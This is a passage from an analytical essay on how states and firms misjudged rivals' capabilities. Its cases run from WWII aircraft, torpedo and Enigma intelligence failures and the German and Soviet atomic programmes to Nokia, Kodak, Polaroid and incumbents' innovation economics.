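Older histories, especially John Dower's, attribute such errors mainly to racism. The racism was obvious in popular books, one of which claimed that inner-ear defects made the Japanese poor pilots. Pyke found no such claims in the classified reports, though they did show some prejudice about national character, and he puts most of the blame on Japanese secrecy. Secrecy explains why so little information arrived, but not what happened to the G3M, which three American officers had been free to examine for an hour.

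The consequences were smaller than is often claimed. The Zero outclassed the American Wildcat in nearly every aspect of flight, but American pilots learned from their first battles how to fight it. Pyke concludes that underrating Japanese aircraft contributed to the early defeats but did not cause them. The same attachés had correctly reported that Japan lacked the machine tools, skilled workers and raw materials for a long air war. He thinks that judgment mattered more.

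### How many of the reports were false

Some scepticism was justified, because the files also contained reports of aircraft that did not exist. In August 1940 a report rated as reliable described a new army dive bomber, which seems to have been a confusion of two real aircraft, one of them the navy's. In November another "reliable" source said the Zero had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the naval attaché traced the design to a Dutch Fokker. An officer who had read that report had some reason to distrust the next one about the Zero, in January.

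These examples do not show how often such reports are false, and the right amount of doubt depends on that rate. If false reports are so common that each new report is only 1.5 times as likely when the breakthrough is real as when it is not, five independent reports raise a 1% chance of a breakthrough to 7% instead of 71%. Direct inspection deserves much more weight than hearsay. If measurements of a wreck are 50 times as likely when the breakthrough is real, they alone raise the same 1% chance to 34%.

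The services do not seem to have discounted reports on that basis. They accepted a source who described a twin-engined Zero, which fitted the belief in copying, and doubted an officer who had sat in the real one. A sensible allowance for false reports would have led them to do the reverse, though with so few reports to compare, this may be chance.

### Whether some failure is inevitable

Even a service that weighs every report correctly must decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives reports of 1,000 new weapons, 10 of which are real. With a sensitive rule, it catches 9 of the 10 but also raises about 50 false alarms. With a stricter rule, it raises only 10 false alarms but catches 6 of the real weapons. Better evidence would improve both rules, but changing the rule alone reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. False alarms also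 do harm, as the American scare over a Soviet "missile gap" around 1960 showed.

Richard Betts's 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* argues that the evidence is usually ambiguous and that each reform that guards against one error invites another. Analysts who always assume the worst waste money and lose their readers' attention, and an appointed devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that everyone ignores. Betts also thought that the most important mistakes usually came from the leaders who received intelligence rather than from those who collected or analysed it. "Without response, warning is useless," he wrote in a later study of surprise attack, which Arnold quotes.

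Ariel Levite replied in 1987 that Betts and others had studied too many failures. Before Pearl Harbor, he argued, the United States never had good information about the target. Six months later it had broken enough of the Japanese naval code to expect the attack on Midway, and it won. In his view, better collection can prevent surprise, and the supposed limits of human judgment matter less. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of intelligence, because by Midway the country was at war and its commanders were looking for an attack. In 2013 Erik Dahl compared successful surprise attacks with foiled ones and found that prevention required both a precise warning and leaders willing to listen.

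Betts's argument is hard to dispute, since no rule for interpreting ambiguous evidence can avoid every error. But it does not show how many failures are unavoidable, or that any particular one was. By the autumn of 1941 the Navy Department had measurements from a wreck and a report from an officer who had sat in the cockpit, and Thach had already shown what a squadron could do with less information.

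## Taking one's own abilities as the limit of the possible

When the War Department told Chennault that no aircraft built to the Nate's specifications could perform so well, its experts were also saying that they could not have designed one. People often conclude that a rival can't do something because they couldn't do it themselves.

A failed attempt shows that a task was too hard for the people who tried it. It shows that the task is too hard for someone else only if those people are at least as able as the other party in the matter being judged, and tried at least as hard. An incumbent looking for a capability gap cannot take this for granted, because whether the challenger is more able is exactly what it wants to know. (Evaluators who use human performance as the yardstick for an AI system have the same difficulty.)

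A failed attempt is still some evidence that a task is infeasible, and its weight depends on the effort behind it. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of being feasible. If a full-scale attempt would succeed four times in five when the task is feasible, its failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If a paper study would find the solution to a feasible task only one time in ten, its failure lowers the chance to about 18%.

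### The oxygen torpedo

An ordinary torpedo of the 1930s burned its fuel in compressed air. Nearly four fifths of air is nitrogen, which takes up space in the tank without helping the fuel burn and leaves a trail of bubbles. Japan's Type 93 torpedo carried almost pure oxygen instead, so it could burn much more fuel and left little wake. Oxygen under pressure explodes when it meets oil or grease, so Japanese engineers started the engine on ordinary air, brought in the oxygen gradually, and smoothed out the sharp bends in the pipes where grease collected.

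The Type 93 could travel about 20 kilometres at 48 knots, or 40 kilometres at 36 knots. The American navy's standard destroyer torpedo, the Mark 15, could travel about 5.5 kilometres at 45 knots, or 14 kilometres at 26.5 knots.

In 1940 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Henri Smith-Hutton, reported that Japan had an oxygen torpedo. By the usual account, specialists at the navy's Bureau of Ordnance replied that this was impossible, because American and British engineers had tried oxygen and failed to make it practical. The specialists had only one second-hand report, so some doubt was reasonable. But the American and British experiments had shown only that oxygen was dangerous to handle, and the specialists had no evidence that Japanese engineers had failed to solve that problem.

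The belief persisted through the first battles. In November 1942, Japanese destroyers torpedoed four American heavy cruisers off Tassafaronga, near Guadalcanal, and sank one. The American commander, Carleton Wright, thought it improbable that the destroyers had hit his ships, because torpedoes like his own could not have reached them from the destroyers' positions. The US Navy recovered an intact Type 93 early in 1943, nearly three years after the attaché's report.

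Japanese engineers had drawn the opposite conclusion. They returned to oxygen in the late 1920s partly because they had heard that British battleships carried oxygen torpedoes. The report was exaggerated, since the British had only enriched the air with oxygen, but it encouraged the Japanese engineers to think the problem could be solved.

### How the German navy cleared Enigma

All the German armed services used the Enigma cipher machine. Polish mathematicians broke it in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain in 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre, read German air force messages from 1940 and naval messages from August 1941. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, they were breaking 77% of the air force's traffic and 18% of the army's by mid-November 1944.

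*Der Fall WICHER*, an article Meyer wrote for the US National Security Agency, describes how the Germans found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers in 1939. Their analysts recognized that enciphering the setting for each message twice was a weakness. But exploiting it would have taken a special machine or a very long run on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had "carried out so great a task". The Poles had built such a machine. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940 and stopped worrying.

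Ludwig Stummel, the officer responsible for the security of naval Enigma, and Erhard Maertens, who became head of naval communications in 1941, conducted the main reviews within the navy. They were judging a system they were in charge of, and they mostly asked whether the enemy could have captured the machine and its settings.

In 1940, after the British sank the submarine U-13, Maertens argued that the cipher could have been compromised only if four unlikely things had all happened, a combination he considered impossible. The crew would have had to leave the machine and its settings intact, and the water-soluble ink on the key lists would have had to survive. The British would then have had to work out how the actual settings differed from the printed ones, and extract the right intelligence from the messages in time to divert a convoy.

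The four events were not independent, because a boarding party that surprises a crew may get the machine, dry documents and talkative prisoners together. If each event had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. If the first event instead made each of the others 80% likely, it would be about 10%. Maertens also left out any attack that did not begin with a capture. His conclusion happened to be right in 1940, when the British could not yet read naval Enigma regularly, but his method would have given the same answer a year later, when they could.

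In August 1941 the British captured another submarine, U-570. Maertens reported in October that the enemy could not currently be reading German messages, then conceded on the next page that this was possible if the British had captured the machine and all its key documents. He also examined a British ambush of a meeting between submarines in the Cape Verde islands. One of the submarines had radioed the location four days earlier, and the British had read the message, but their attack failed. Maertens ruled out a broken cipher because he could not believe that the British would bungle such a good opportunity.

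Heavy submarine losses prompted another review in early 1943. By then the Germans had recovered a radar set with an unexpectedly short wavelength from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam, and Admiral Karl Dönitz accepted that airborne radar explained nearly all the enemy's knowledge of his submarines' positions. Ratcliff's article *Search for Security* argues that the navy's investigators credited the Allies with better radar and location technology but not with better codebreaking. They could admit that the enemy was ahead in radar, where they had captured equipment to examine, so pride alone does not explain their misjudgment of Allied codebreaking.

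That August an agent in the United States reported that the Americans were reading submarine signals. According to *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a wartime history by American naval intelligence, the German naval staff called this "very improbable" in its war diary but ordered another careful check. The history also reports that submarines encountered Allied forces at 21 of their 48 major rendezvous at sea between September 1943 and March 1944. After losing the supply ship *Brake* in March 1944, the German navy sent out emergency cipher settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. These would have protected the cipher from someone with a stolen key list, but they did not stop the codebreakers. Investigators later apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by locating their radio transmissions.

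The reviewers had good reason to investigate physical capture, since documents from captured vessels did help the British break naval Enigma. But they were looking for the cause of particular losses, and radar, aircraft patrols or treason could explain almost any of them. A better test would have been to announce a false meeting in an empty part of the ocean, send the message only by Enigma, and watch from a distance to see whether the British turned up.

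### Why experts could clear a broken machine

Mathematicians in the army and the armed forces' high command did study codebreaking, and they were good at it. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), an American study based on captured papers and interrogations, found that they had understood every weakness of the machine. They knew by 1943 at the latest that someone who could guess part of a message could in theory recover the machine's settings.

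An army Enigma had about 150 million million million possible settings, far too many to try one by one. The plugboard accounted for nearly all of them. Otto Buggisch, one of the army's mathematicians, saw that an enemy might deal with the rotors first, which had only 60 × 26² × 25 arrangements, or about a million. With a guessed stretch of text, known as a crib, a codebreaker can test each rotor arrangement by working out which plugboard connections the guess would require. If those connections contradict each other, the arrangement is wrong. British machines called bombes made these tests electrically.

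Whether this attack was practical depended on how easily an enemy could obtain cribs and how many machines it would build. The German mathematicians had little means of judging either. Walter Fricke, who worked on cipher security, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack their own side's messages as they would foreign ones, but had never received any. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) confirms that the army refused to hand them over. Codebreakers at Bletchley were finding cribs in weather reports and in identical messages sent under different keys. An analyst who studied only the machine could not have known how often its operators sent such messages.

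The Germans judged how many machines the enemy would build by the effort they would have made themselves. In a report of July 1944, the German navy accepted that someone might break Enigma with an extraordinary outlay on machinery. It could imagine a suitable machine but had no plans to build one, because the problem did not seem to justify such a difficult project. Weierud and Zabell conclude that the German military could not imagine a government investing as much in codebreaking as Britain and the United States did.

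The same month, a naval lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about Enigma, began studying its security with a staff of twelve. Within six months he had found an attack that needed a 25-letter crib (known or guessed plaintext). Against the army's three-rotor machine, the attack would take 70,000 punched cards and roughly 220 hours of sorting, so ten sorting machines could test a guess in a day. He pointed out that an enemy could have prepared the cards at the start of the war and used them ever since. The navy gave him a medal and changed one rotor. According to the Army Security Agency, there is no sign the army's experts were worried when they saw his results.

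The evidence was also scattered, so each office could dismiss its own piece as isolated. Meyer found that the navy apparently did not know about the Polish discoveries, and that the armed forces' cipher experts did not know about the agent's report from America.

Part of the German failure was a failure to act on warnings. Fricke recalled that when the experts warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the signals staff answered that Germany had won all its battles so far with them. Meyer cites an army war diary from March 1944 that discusses solving Enigma with elaborate machinery, and he notes that commanders increasingly kept their most secret orders off Enigma. His evidence contradicts the Army Security Agency study's claim that no hint of the Allied success ever reached Germany. A rotor with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, and American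 analysts thought it would probably have stopped the daily reading of Enigma. The Germans put off deciding on it because they still considered the machine secure.

The mathematicians' recollections come from interrogations after Germany had lost the war, when they had reason to claim that soldiers had ignored their good advice. But their interrogators had not told them that Enigma was broken, which makes their criticisms more credible.

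The belief outlasted the war by decades. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the navy's codebreaking service, wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He argued that they would have boasted about it, and that his service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it was reading. This was a good argument, and the evidence he expected did appear at least once. In March 1944 his service deciphered an American estimate of a submarine's position that came from an Enigma message. The Germans questioned the submarine's captain, who knew of no enemy sighting that could explain the estimate, but radio direction-finding could still have explained it. German veterans accepted the truth only in 1974, after Britain allowed the story to be published. By then 35 years had passed since the first deciphered messages turned up in Poland.

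### The physicists at Farm Hall

Ten German scientists who had worked on nuclear research learned of their mistake on the evening of 6 August 1945. The British had interned them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and were recording their conversations through hidden microphones. A British officer told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner.

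Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When Hahn said no, Heisenberg replied that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms, and suggested that some amateur in America had bluffed the government. He could believe that the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The Germans had worked on fission for more than six years without completing a reactor. Until the announcement they had assumed they were ahead, and Heisenberg had offered after his capture to show American colleagues his results.

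The nine o'clock news settled the matter, reporting that the project had cost £500 million and employed as many as 125,000 people. Later that evening, Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 workers.

Heisenberg explained to Hahn why he had thought a bomb would need so much uranium. Splitting about 10²⁴ atoms takes 80 doublings, and a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions. After 80 random steps of that length, a neutron would typically be about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from its starting point, so he took that as the radius of the bomb. A uranium sphere of that size weighs more than 12 tonnes. But the reaction grows as long as each generation produces more neutrons than it loses, so a far smaller sphere can work without keeping each neutron inside for all 80 steps. The Hiroshima bomb contained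 about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Within about a week, Heisenberg had worked out a much better theory, which gave an answer in the tens of kilograms.

Historians disagree about whether he had believed the larger figure all along, because a German army report of 1942 had put the requirement at 10 to 100 kilograms. Either way, the physicists had judged what anyone could do during the war by their own small project.

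### The Soviet bomb

Four years later the Americans, who had experience building an atomic bomb, still misjudged when the Soviet Union would have one. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the test, and on 19 September a panel of scientists had agreed that the dust came from a bomb.

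American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had a nuclear programme. They had reports of uranium mining and of German scientists working in the country, but almost nothing from inside the main plants. They estimated how long a bomb would take partly from the supposed shortage of uranium and partly from the American project, assuming that a poorer country with weaker industry would take longer. This differs from the inference at Farm Hall because nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could eventually build a bomb, and analysts treated the American record as a limit only on how quickly it could do so.

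Without that assumption, the American record closely predicted the Soviet timeline. The Americans had taken about 31 months from their first working reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946, and the same interval would have put its first test in late July 1949, about a month before it took place. Nobody in Washington could make this calculation at the time, because they didn't know when the Soviet reactor had started. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American project's science, had advised that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years.

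A follower also has advantages the leader lacked. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb, which they largely copied. They could therefore build a bomb as quickly as the Americans had without having to be as able.

### When the inference held

In late 1944, Allied investigators judged Germany's bomb program correctly. The Alsos mission, an American team sent to Europe to investigate German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg that November and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, saw from them that the Germans had no working reactor and no large plant for separating uranium. He concluded that they had no bomb and would not have one soon. British scientific intelligence already believed this. In April 1945 the mission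 found the last German reactor at Haigerloch, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

The American project was far ahead of the German one Goudsmit was judging, and it had shown what a bomb required. He also had the Germans' papers. Without them, he could have said only that Germany probably lacked the means to build a bomb, since it might have found an easier method. The analysts of 1949 also knew how to build a bomb, but they had no comparable evidence about the Soviet plants and had to rely on assumptions about Soviet industry.

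The Allies' confidence in their own cipher machines was justified too. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another American naval history, records that the Germans failed to break the US Navy's ciphers or Typex, a British machine that resembled Enigma. The Allies had broken Enigma on an industrial scale, so they judged a similar machine from experience of attacking one, while the Germans judged Enigma from theory. The Germans' failure against Typex may also have made Enigma look safer to them. Meyer reports that after the war German codebreakers excused that failure by saying that Enigma was unreadable.

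This experience did not protect all Allied communications. The Germans read much of the traffic in Naval Cipher No. 3, a manual code the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. Evidence came from German submarine signals, which contained suspiciously accurate notices of expected convoys. The Allies confirmed the breach only in May 1943 and replaced the cipher in June.

Bletchley's experts also misjudged a cipher they were attacking. The German Foreign Office protected some messages by adding numbers from a pad, using each page only once. If the numbers are truly random, nobody can break such a system, and the British regarded this one as unbreakable. But a machine with 240 wheels had printed the pages, and the numbers followed a pattern. American codebreakers worked out how the machine's wheels moved, and the Allies began reading the messages at the start of 1945.

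## Warnings inside firms that were softened or not acted on

In 1942, cipher experts told the German army that an enemy could solve its hand ciphers, but the signals staff set the warning aside. In a large firm, a warning can also weaken on its way up, because each manager who passes it on may have a reason to soften it. The phone maker Nokia is an unusually well-documented case.

### What Nokia's managers told each other

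In 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia sold 49% of the world's smartphones and Apple sold 3%. By 2010, Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had risen to 16%. Nokia replaced its chief executive that year, adopted Microsoft's smartphone software in 2011, and later sold its phone business to Microsoft.

*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews for its account of what went wrong. The 51 people interviewed were the chief executive, 17 other executives and vice presidents, 19 directors, 11 managers and engineers, and three outside consultants.

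Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had good specifications for it. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that it would run on Apple's own operating system. When the chief executive received a warning in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens, he forwarded it to his subordinates and asked them to act.

These executives feared competitors and shareholders. Nokia's smartphones ran mainly on Symbian, an ageing operating system, and a replacement was years away. Executives who missed quarterly targets could lose their jobs, and admitting that Symbian was inferior could have hurt sales. Top managers therefore demanded touch-screen phones quickly but played down the danger that made the phones urgent. After Apple introduced the iPhone, the chief executive said publicly that he had seen nothing that would require Nokia to change its thinking.

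Middle managers mostly feared people inside Nokia. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Managers who reported problems thought they might lose their projects, standing or jobs. Few feared Apple. Some thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster radio technology that Nokia already offered. They also compared rivals' current phones with phones Nokia was still developing.

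Many middle managers promised delivery dates they did not believe in. One software unit kept quiet about a delay, hoping another unit would have to admit to one first. A manager recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart to make the results look better. The top team included no software engineers, so its members could not tell from a demonstration how much work remained. One member said phones came out one or two years late, but people always spoke of them as only a month or two away. Because the phones always seemed nearly ready, nobody began improvements that would have taken six months.

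The warning about touch screens reached Nokia's chief executive intact, but the warnings about the firm's own software did not. People can report a rival's strength without admitting a failure of their own, whereas the Qing officials who sent false reports to their emperor were hiding their own defeats. A capability gap depends on the abilities of both sides. Nokia's executives judged Apple fairly well but overrated their own firm, so they underestimated how long they would need to respond.

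### How a warning fades

Small distortions compound quickly in a hierarchy. Suppose engineers expect a phone to be 12 months late, and each of five levels of management reports only 80% of the delay it was told about. The reported delay shrinks to 9.6 months, then 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 and 3.9. The final figure is about a third of the engineers' estimate (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although each level cut the figure it received by only a fifth.

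A chief executive who knew that each of five levels passed on 80% of the delay reported to it could estimate the true delay by multiplying the final figure by about three. But a small error in that percentage would change the estimate a lot. A reported delay of 3.9 months would mean a true delay of less than 7 months if each level passed on 90%, and nearly two years if each passed on 70%. At Nokia the loss seems to have been worse than in this example. For a one-year delay to be reported as one month after five levels, each level would have to pass on only about 61%.

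Nokia's executives also chose whom to believe. One software vice president said he lost responsibilities because somebody else always promised to do what he had called impossible. Choosing the most attractive promise leads to too much optimism even when everybody is honest. Suppose five teams estimate the length of a job that will actually take 18 months. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 months, the shortest estimate will average between 13 and 14 months. An executive who always picks the team with the shortest estimate will therefore be disappointed repeatedly.

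Vuori and Huy nevertheless put fear at the centre of their explanation. They showed their account to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 accepted it. They also sent a summary to 331 people who had been managers at Nokia during those years, and specifically invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, but the views of the other 294 are unknown. The interviews took place after Nokia's collapse, when managers had reason to blame a frightening boss instead of their own judgment.

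Documents from the time are strong evidence of fear inside Nokia. A consultant's report in 2007 identified a lack of courage as a problem at the company, and a former employee described an "atmosphere of fear" in a book written in 2008. It is less certain that fear caused Nokia's failure. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs frightened his managers at Apple too. They suggest that he knew the iPhone's technology too well for his staff to mislead him. If so, Nokia's executives might have coped with a frightened staff had they understood software.

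### Polaroid and Kodak

The shift from film to digital photography ruined two firms whose engineers had worked on digital technology for years. Polaroid, which made instant cameras, began researching electronic imaging in the early 1980s. By the end of that decade, about two fifths of its research spending went to digital imaging. Its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the firm did not sell one until 1996.

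Polaroid sold its cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. Its senior managers expected digital products to make money the same way, but a digital camera uses no film. The managers gave little support to plans for a camera that would have to earn a profit by itself. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid to study how managers' understanding of the world affects the abilities a firm builds. A belief about profits held back Polaroid's digital camera, and engineers could not disprove that belief by building a better prototype.

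Kodak was a much larger firm, with more than 145,000 employees in the 1980s. In 1975 its engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera that weighed about 3.6 kilograms and took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture on cassette tape. The picture had 10,000 pixels, far too few to compete with film. In the popular story, Kodak's managers suppressed the invention and then failed to anticipate the shift to digital cameras.

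In 1981, after Sony announced an electronic camera, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied whether such cameras could replace film. He concluded that they could, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports Kodak forecasts from as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly what happened.

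Kodak's spending is stronger evidence of what its leaders believed than a correct forecast in its files. A firm of that size makes many forecasts, and a historian who knows the outcome will notice the ones that came true. Vinokurova and Kapoor studied internal documents and interviewed 27 of the firm's decision-makers. They found heavy investment in digital research and dozens of digital products from the 1980s onwards. Kodak also set up separate business units, bought other firms and hired two chief executives from outside who had run digital businesses. In the mid-1990s its leaders even invited bids for the company.

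Vinokurova and Kapoor think these efforts failed partly because Kodak's leaders wanted digital products to be as profitable as film. The leaders applied that standard until the late 1990s, and none of the new products met it. They also did not know how the technology would develop or which business would make money from it. They changed direction often, which left employees unsure what the firm was trying to do.

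Companies were selling early digital cameras by the mid-1980s, but ordinary consumers did not buy many until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, Kodak's film business kept growing and remained very profitable while its digital ventures disappointed, so each year film seemed the better investment. If Kodak had staked the company on Barabba's ten-year estimate, it would have been ready in 1991 and then waited several more years for customers.

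Kodak's later history also suggests that Polaroid's managers were partly right. By the mid-2000s Kodak had the top market share in digital cameras, but it still went bankrupt in 2012. Camera sales could not replace the profit from film. Fujifilm survived by moving into other businesses, so a response was possible, though it meant accepting that photography would no longer support the firm. Kodak recognized the threat more than twenty years before it became decisive, so its failure was in how it responded.

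### When delay pays

A firm can also understand a new product perfectly and decide to wait. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the main reason in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. Let π₀ be the incumbent's profit from the old product and π₁ the profit from a new product that would replace it. Then

incumbent's gain from the new product = π₁ − π₀

entrant's gain from the new product = π₁.

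Let π₀ be the profit from the old product, π₁ the profit from the new one, and C the cost of developing the new one. An entrant will develop it if π₁ is greater than C, but an incumbent will do so only if π₁ − π₀ is greater than C. Suppose the old product earns 70, the new one would earn 100, and development costs 50. The entrant would come out 50 ahead. The incumbent would spend 50 to raise its profit by 30, so it does better to wait.

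The comparison assumes that the incumbent keeps its old profit if it does nothing. Suppose instead that an entrant might launch the new product and cut the incumbent's profit from 70 to 10. If the incumbent invests first, it keeps the entrant out and earns 100 − 50 = 50. If it waits, its expected profit is 70 − 60p, where p is the chance that the entrant arrives. Investing is better when p is greater than one third.

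An incumbent that puts this chance at 20% will therefore wait, and its accountants can show that waiting is rational. If the true chance is 50%, waiting is a mistake. Someone who later read the firm's papers would find a deliberate, well-argued decision, even though it rested on misjudging the challenger.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines the computer disk drive industry between 1981 and 1998, where Christensen had blamed incumbents' failures on the demands of existing customers. Incumbents innovated less readily than entrants, and Igami estimates that the replacement effect, the fear of losing sales of their old products, can explain at least 57% of the difference. Incumbents lagged even though innovating cost them substantially less and they had strong reasons to act before their rivals did.

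Nobody can observe such motives directly, so Igami inferred them from a model of the industry, described in a draft of the same study (Igami, 2011). Igami used sales figures for 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives to estimate how readily buyers switched between sizes, and so how many sales of the new drive would replace sales of the old one. Igami then calculated how much profit firms would make with different numbers of competitors, and inferred the cost of adopting the new size from firms' decisions to enter, leave, wait or adopt. Finally, Igami ran the model with firms that ignored the loss of their old sales, to see how much of the difference between incumbents and entrants disappeared.

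The model assumes that firms have accurate expectations, on average, about how their industry will develop. If managers held back because they underestimated the 3.5-inch drive, the model would treat them as if they faced higher costs. The remaining 43% therefore does not measure how much of the delay came from underestimating the drive. The study is good evidence that incumbents had a strong financial reason to delay, but it cannot show what their managers believed.

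### Why firms reward the old work

Leaders who decide to act must still persuade their firm's employees to work on something new. Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*, divide explanations of incumbents' failures into three kinds: firms do not recognize what a technology means, they recognize it but rationally decide not to act, or they invest heavily and still cannot match new firms. They argue that this division does not hold inside a firm, because beliefs and incentives are too closely connected.

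They start from a simple formula for what an employee receives:

W = w₀ + bP

Compensation, W, includes promotions and status as well as money. W = w₀ + bP, where w₀ is fixed and b is the reward for each unit of P, the signs of useful work that a manager can see, such as the number of new products or a division's results. Managers choose signs that years of experience have taught them to associate with profit. The formula therefore depends on their beliefs about how the firm makes money.

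Most of this arrangement is unwritten. An engineer works nights and weekends because managers have promised to look after people who do the right thing and have kept that promise before. When a technology is radically new, nobody knows yet what the right thing is. A manager can announce new performance measures, but employees have never seen anyone rewarded for meeting them. Those who worked hard to meet the old ones may feel that the firm has broken its word.

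Kaplan and Henderson's argument about incentives may help to explain why firms that announce a new direction often continue in the old one. Nokia's top managers wanted better software, but they rewarded the people who promised phones soonest. Employees could reasonably conclude that delivering a phone on time mattered more than repairing Symbian. The argument is theoretical, and Kaplan and Henderson do not test how much difference incentives make. But if they are right, a firm's leaders can accept that a capability gap exists while the firm still pays and promotes people according to the older belief.

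### How often incumbents lead the change

Nokia, Polaroid and Kodak are famous because they failed. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, started with products instead of well-known failures. They looked for major innovations in household goods and office products since 1850 and found enough information on 64. Three experts rated how new each innovation's technology was and how much more it offered customers, and 53 scored high enough on both to count as radical. Chandy and Tellis then identified the first firm to sell each one and called it an incumbent if it had made or sold the previous generation of products.

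| Period | Radical innovations | Introduced by incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| After the Second World War | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Whole period | 53 | 25 (47%) |

Firms with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42% of the radical innovations, although they never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers. General Electric sold the first fluorescent lamps while it dominated the market for ordinary light bulbs. Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, sold the first analogue quartz watch after having two of its divisions compete on the design.

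These figures refute the claim that incumbents hardly ever introduce radical products, but they do not show that a typical incumbent does so, because only one firm can be first. If ten firms make mechanical watches and one introduces the quartz watch, an incumbent has led the change even though the other nine have not. The Swiss watchmaker SSIH, for example, adopted quartz so late that its position had already weakened badly. Chandy and Tellis also studied only products that sold well and did not examine whether the innovators stayed ahead.

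In April 1945, Kodak's staff described a new way of copying documents with static electricity in the company's monthly bulletin of technical abstracts. Managers at Haloid, a much smaller competitor that made photographic copiers, read about it there. Kodak and other large firms turned down the chance to license the process. Haloid licensed it and later renamed itself Xerox.

Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, followed 58 firms that were leaders in their industries around 1990, regardless of how they fared, and traced their responses to a new technology over the next 30 years. The six industries were pharmaceuticals, electricity, cars, film studios, newspapers and retail banks. Most of the firms adapted cautiously and survived.

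Drug companies had plenty of time to adopt biotechnology. Several of the largest showed little interest in it for years and earned less than 5% of their sales from it in 2005. By 2020 every drug company in the study got at least 10% of its drug sales from biotechnology, often after buying smaller firms that had done the early work. Moving early was risky. Roche paid $2.1 billion for control of the biotechnology firm Genentech in 1990, and Genentech later supplied Roche's three best-selling drugs. But Eli Lilly bought the biotechnology firm Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it ten years later for $10 million.

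Film studios recognized the change the internet would bring and reacted to it long before streaming films to the home became practical, in about 2005. Three of the six studios made large early investments in the internet, but none gained a lasting advantage. Disney had already invested heavily in internet services by 1999, when its chief executive said he was determined not to be "in a railroad car as jets fly over us". It closed those services in 2001 at a loss of $800 million.

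Birkinshaw distinguishes technologies that change how firms make a product from those that change how customers use it. Incumbents usually had more time to adapt to the first kind, and their sales networks and customer relationships kept their value. In photography, both changes came in quick succession, as digital sensors replaced film and people then began sharing pictures online instead of printing them. This left Kodak with few assets useful in the new business, so its case may not be typical.

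Camera makers later adopted a new type of light-sensing chip called CMOS. In *When dinosaurs fly*, Roy, Lampert and Stoyneva (2018) found that large firms could renew themselves during this shift if they had related technologies and in-house divisions that would use the chips.

Birkinshaw chose his industries largely for convenience, and most of the firms were large and Western. But because he selected firms by their position before the change, his results are a better guide to how often large incumbents survive than any collection of famous failures. Many of these firms responded slowly, often with little harm to themselves, so a late response is weak evidence that managers had not understood the technology.

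### Blindness or choice

No study has counted how many firms failed because they did not recognize a threat and how many because they chose not to act on it. A rough way to sort the cases is to ask whether managers would have decided differently with an accurate forecast. If not, failure to recognize the threat was not the problem.

By this test, many disk-drive makers would have delayed anyway, because delay protected their existing profits. Kodak had an accurate forecast in 1978 but still could not find a business to replace film. Nokia's executives would probably have acted differently if they had known how long their software would take. Within about five months of his appointment, a new chief executive abandoned the plan to rely on Nokia's own software, though he had also seen the earlier phones fail. Polaroid is harder to classify, because its managers doubted that anyone could make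 enough money from digital cameras, and Kodak's experience suggests that their doubt was reasonable.

Failing to notice a new technology therefore seems to explain only a small part of these failures. Deliberate delay explains more. A large group of decisions falls between the two, where managers knew about the technology but misjudged the timing, the likely profits or their own firm's abilities. These decisions are hard to classify because, as the numerical example of the entrant shows, a modest error about a challenger can make waiting look sensible.

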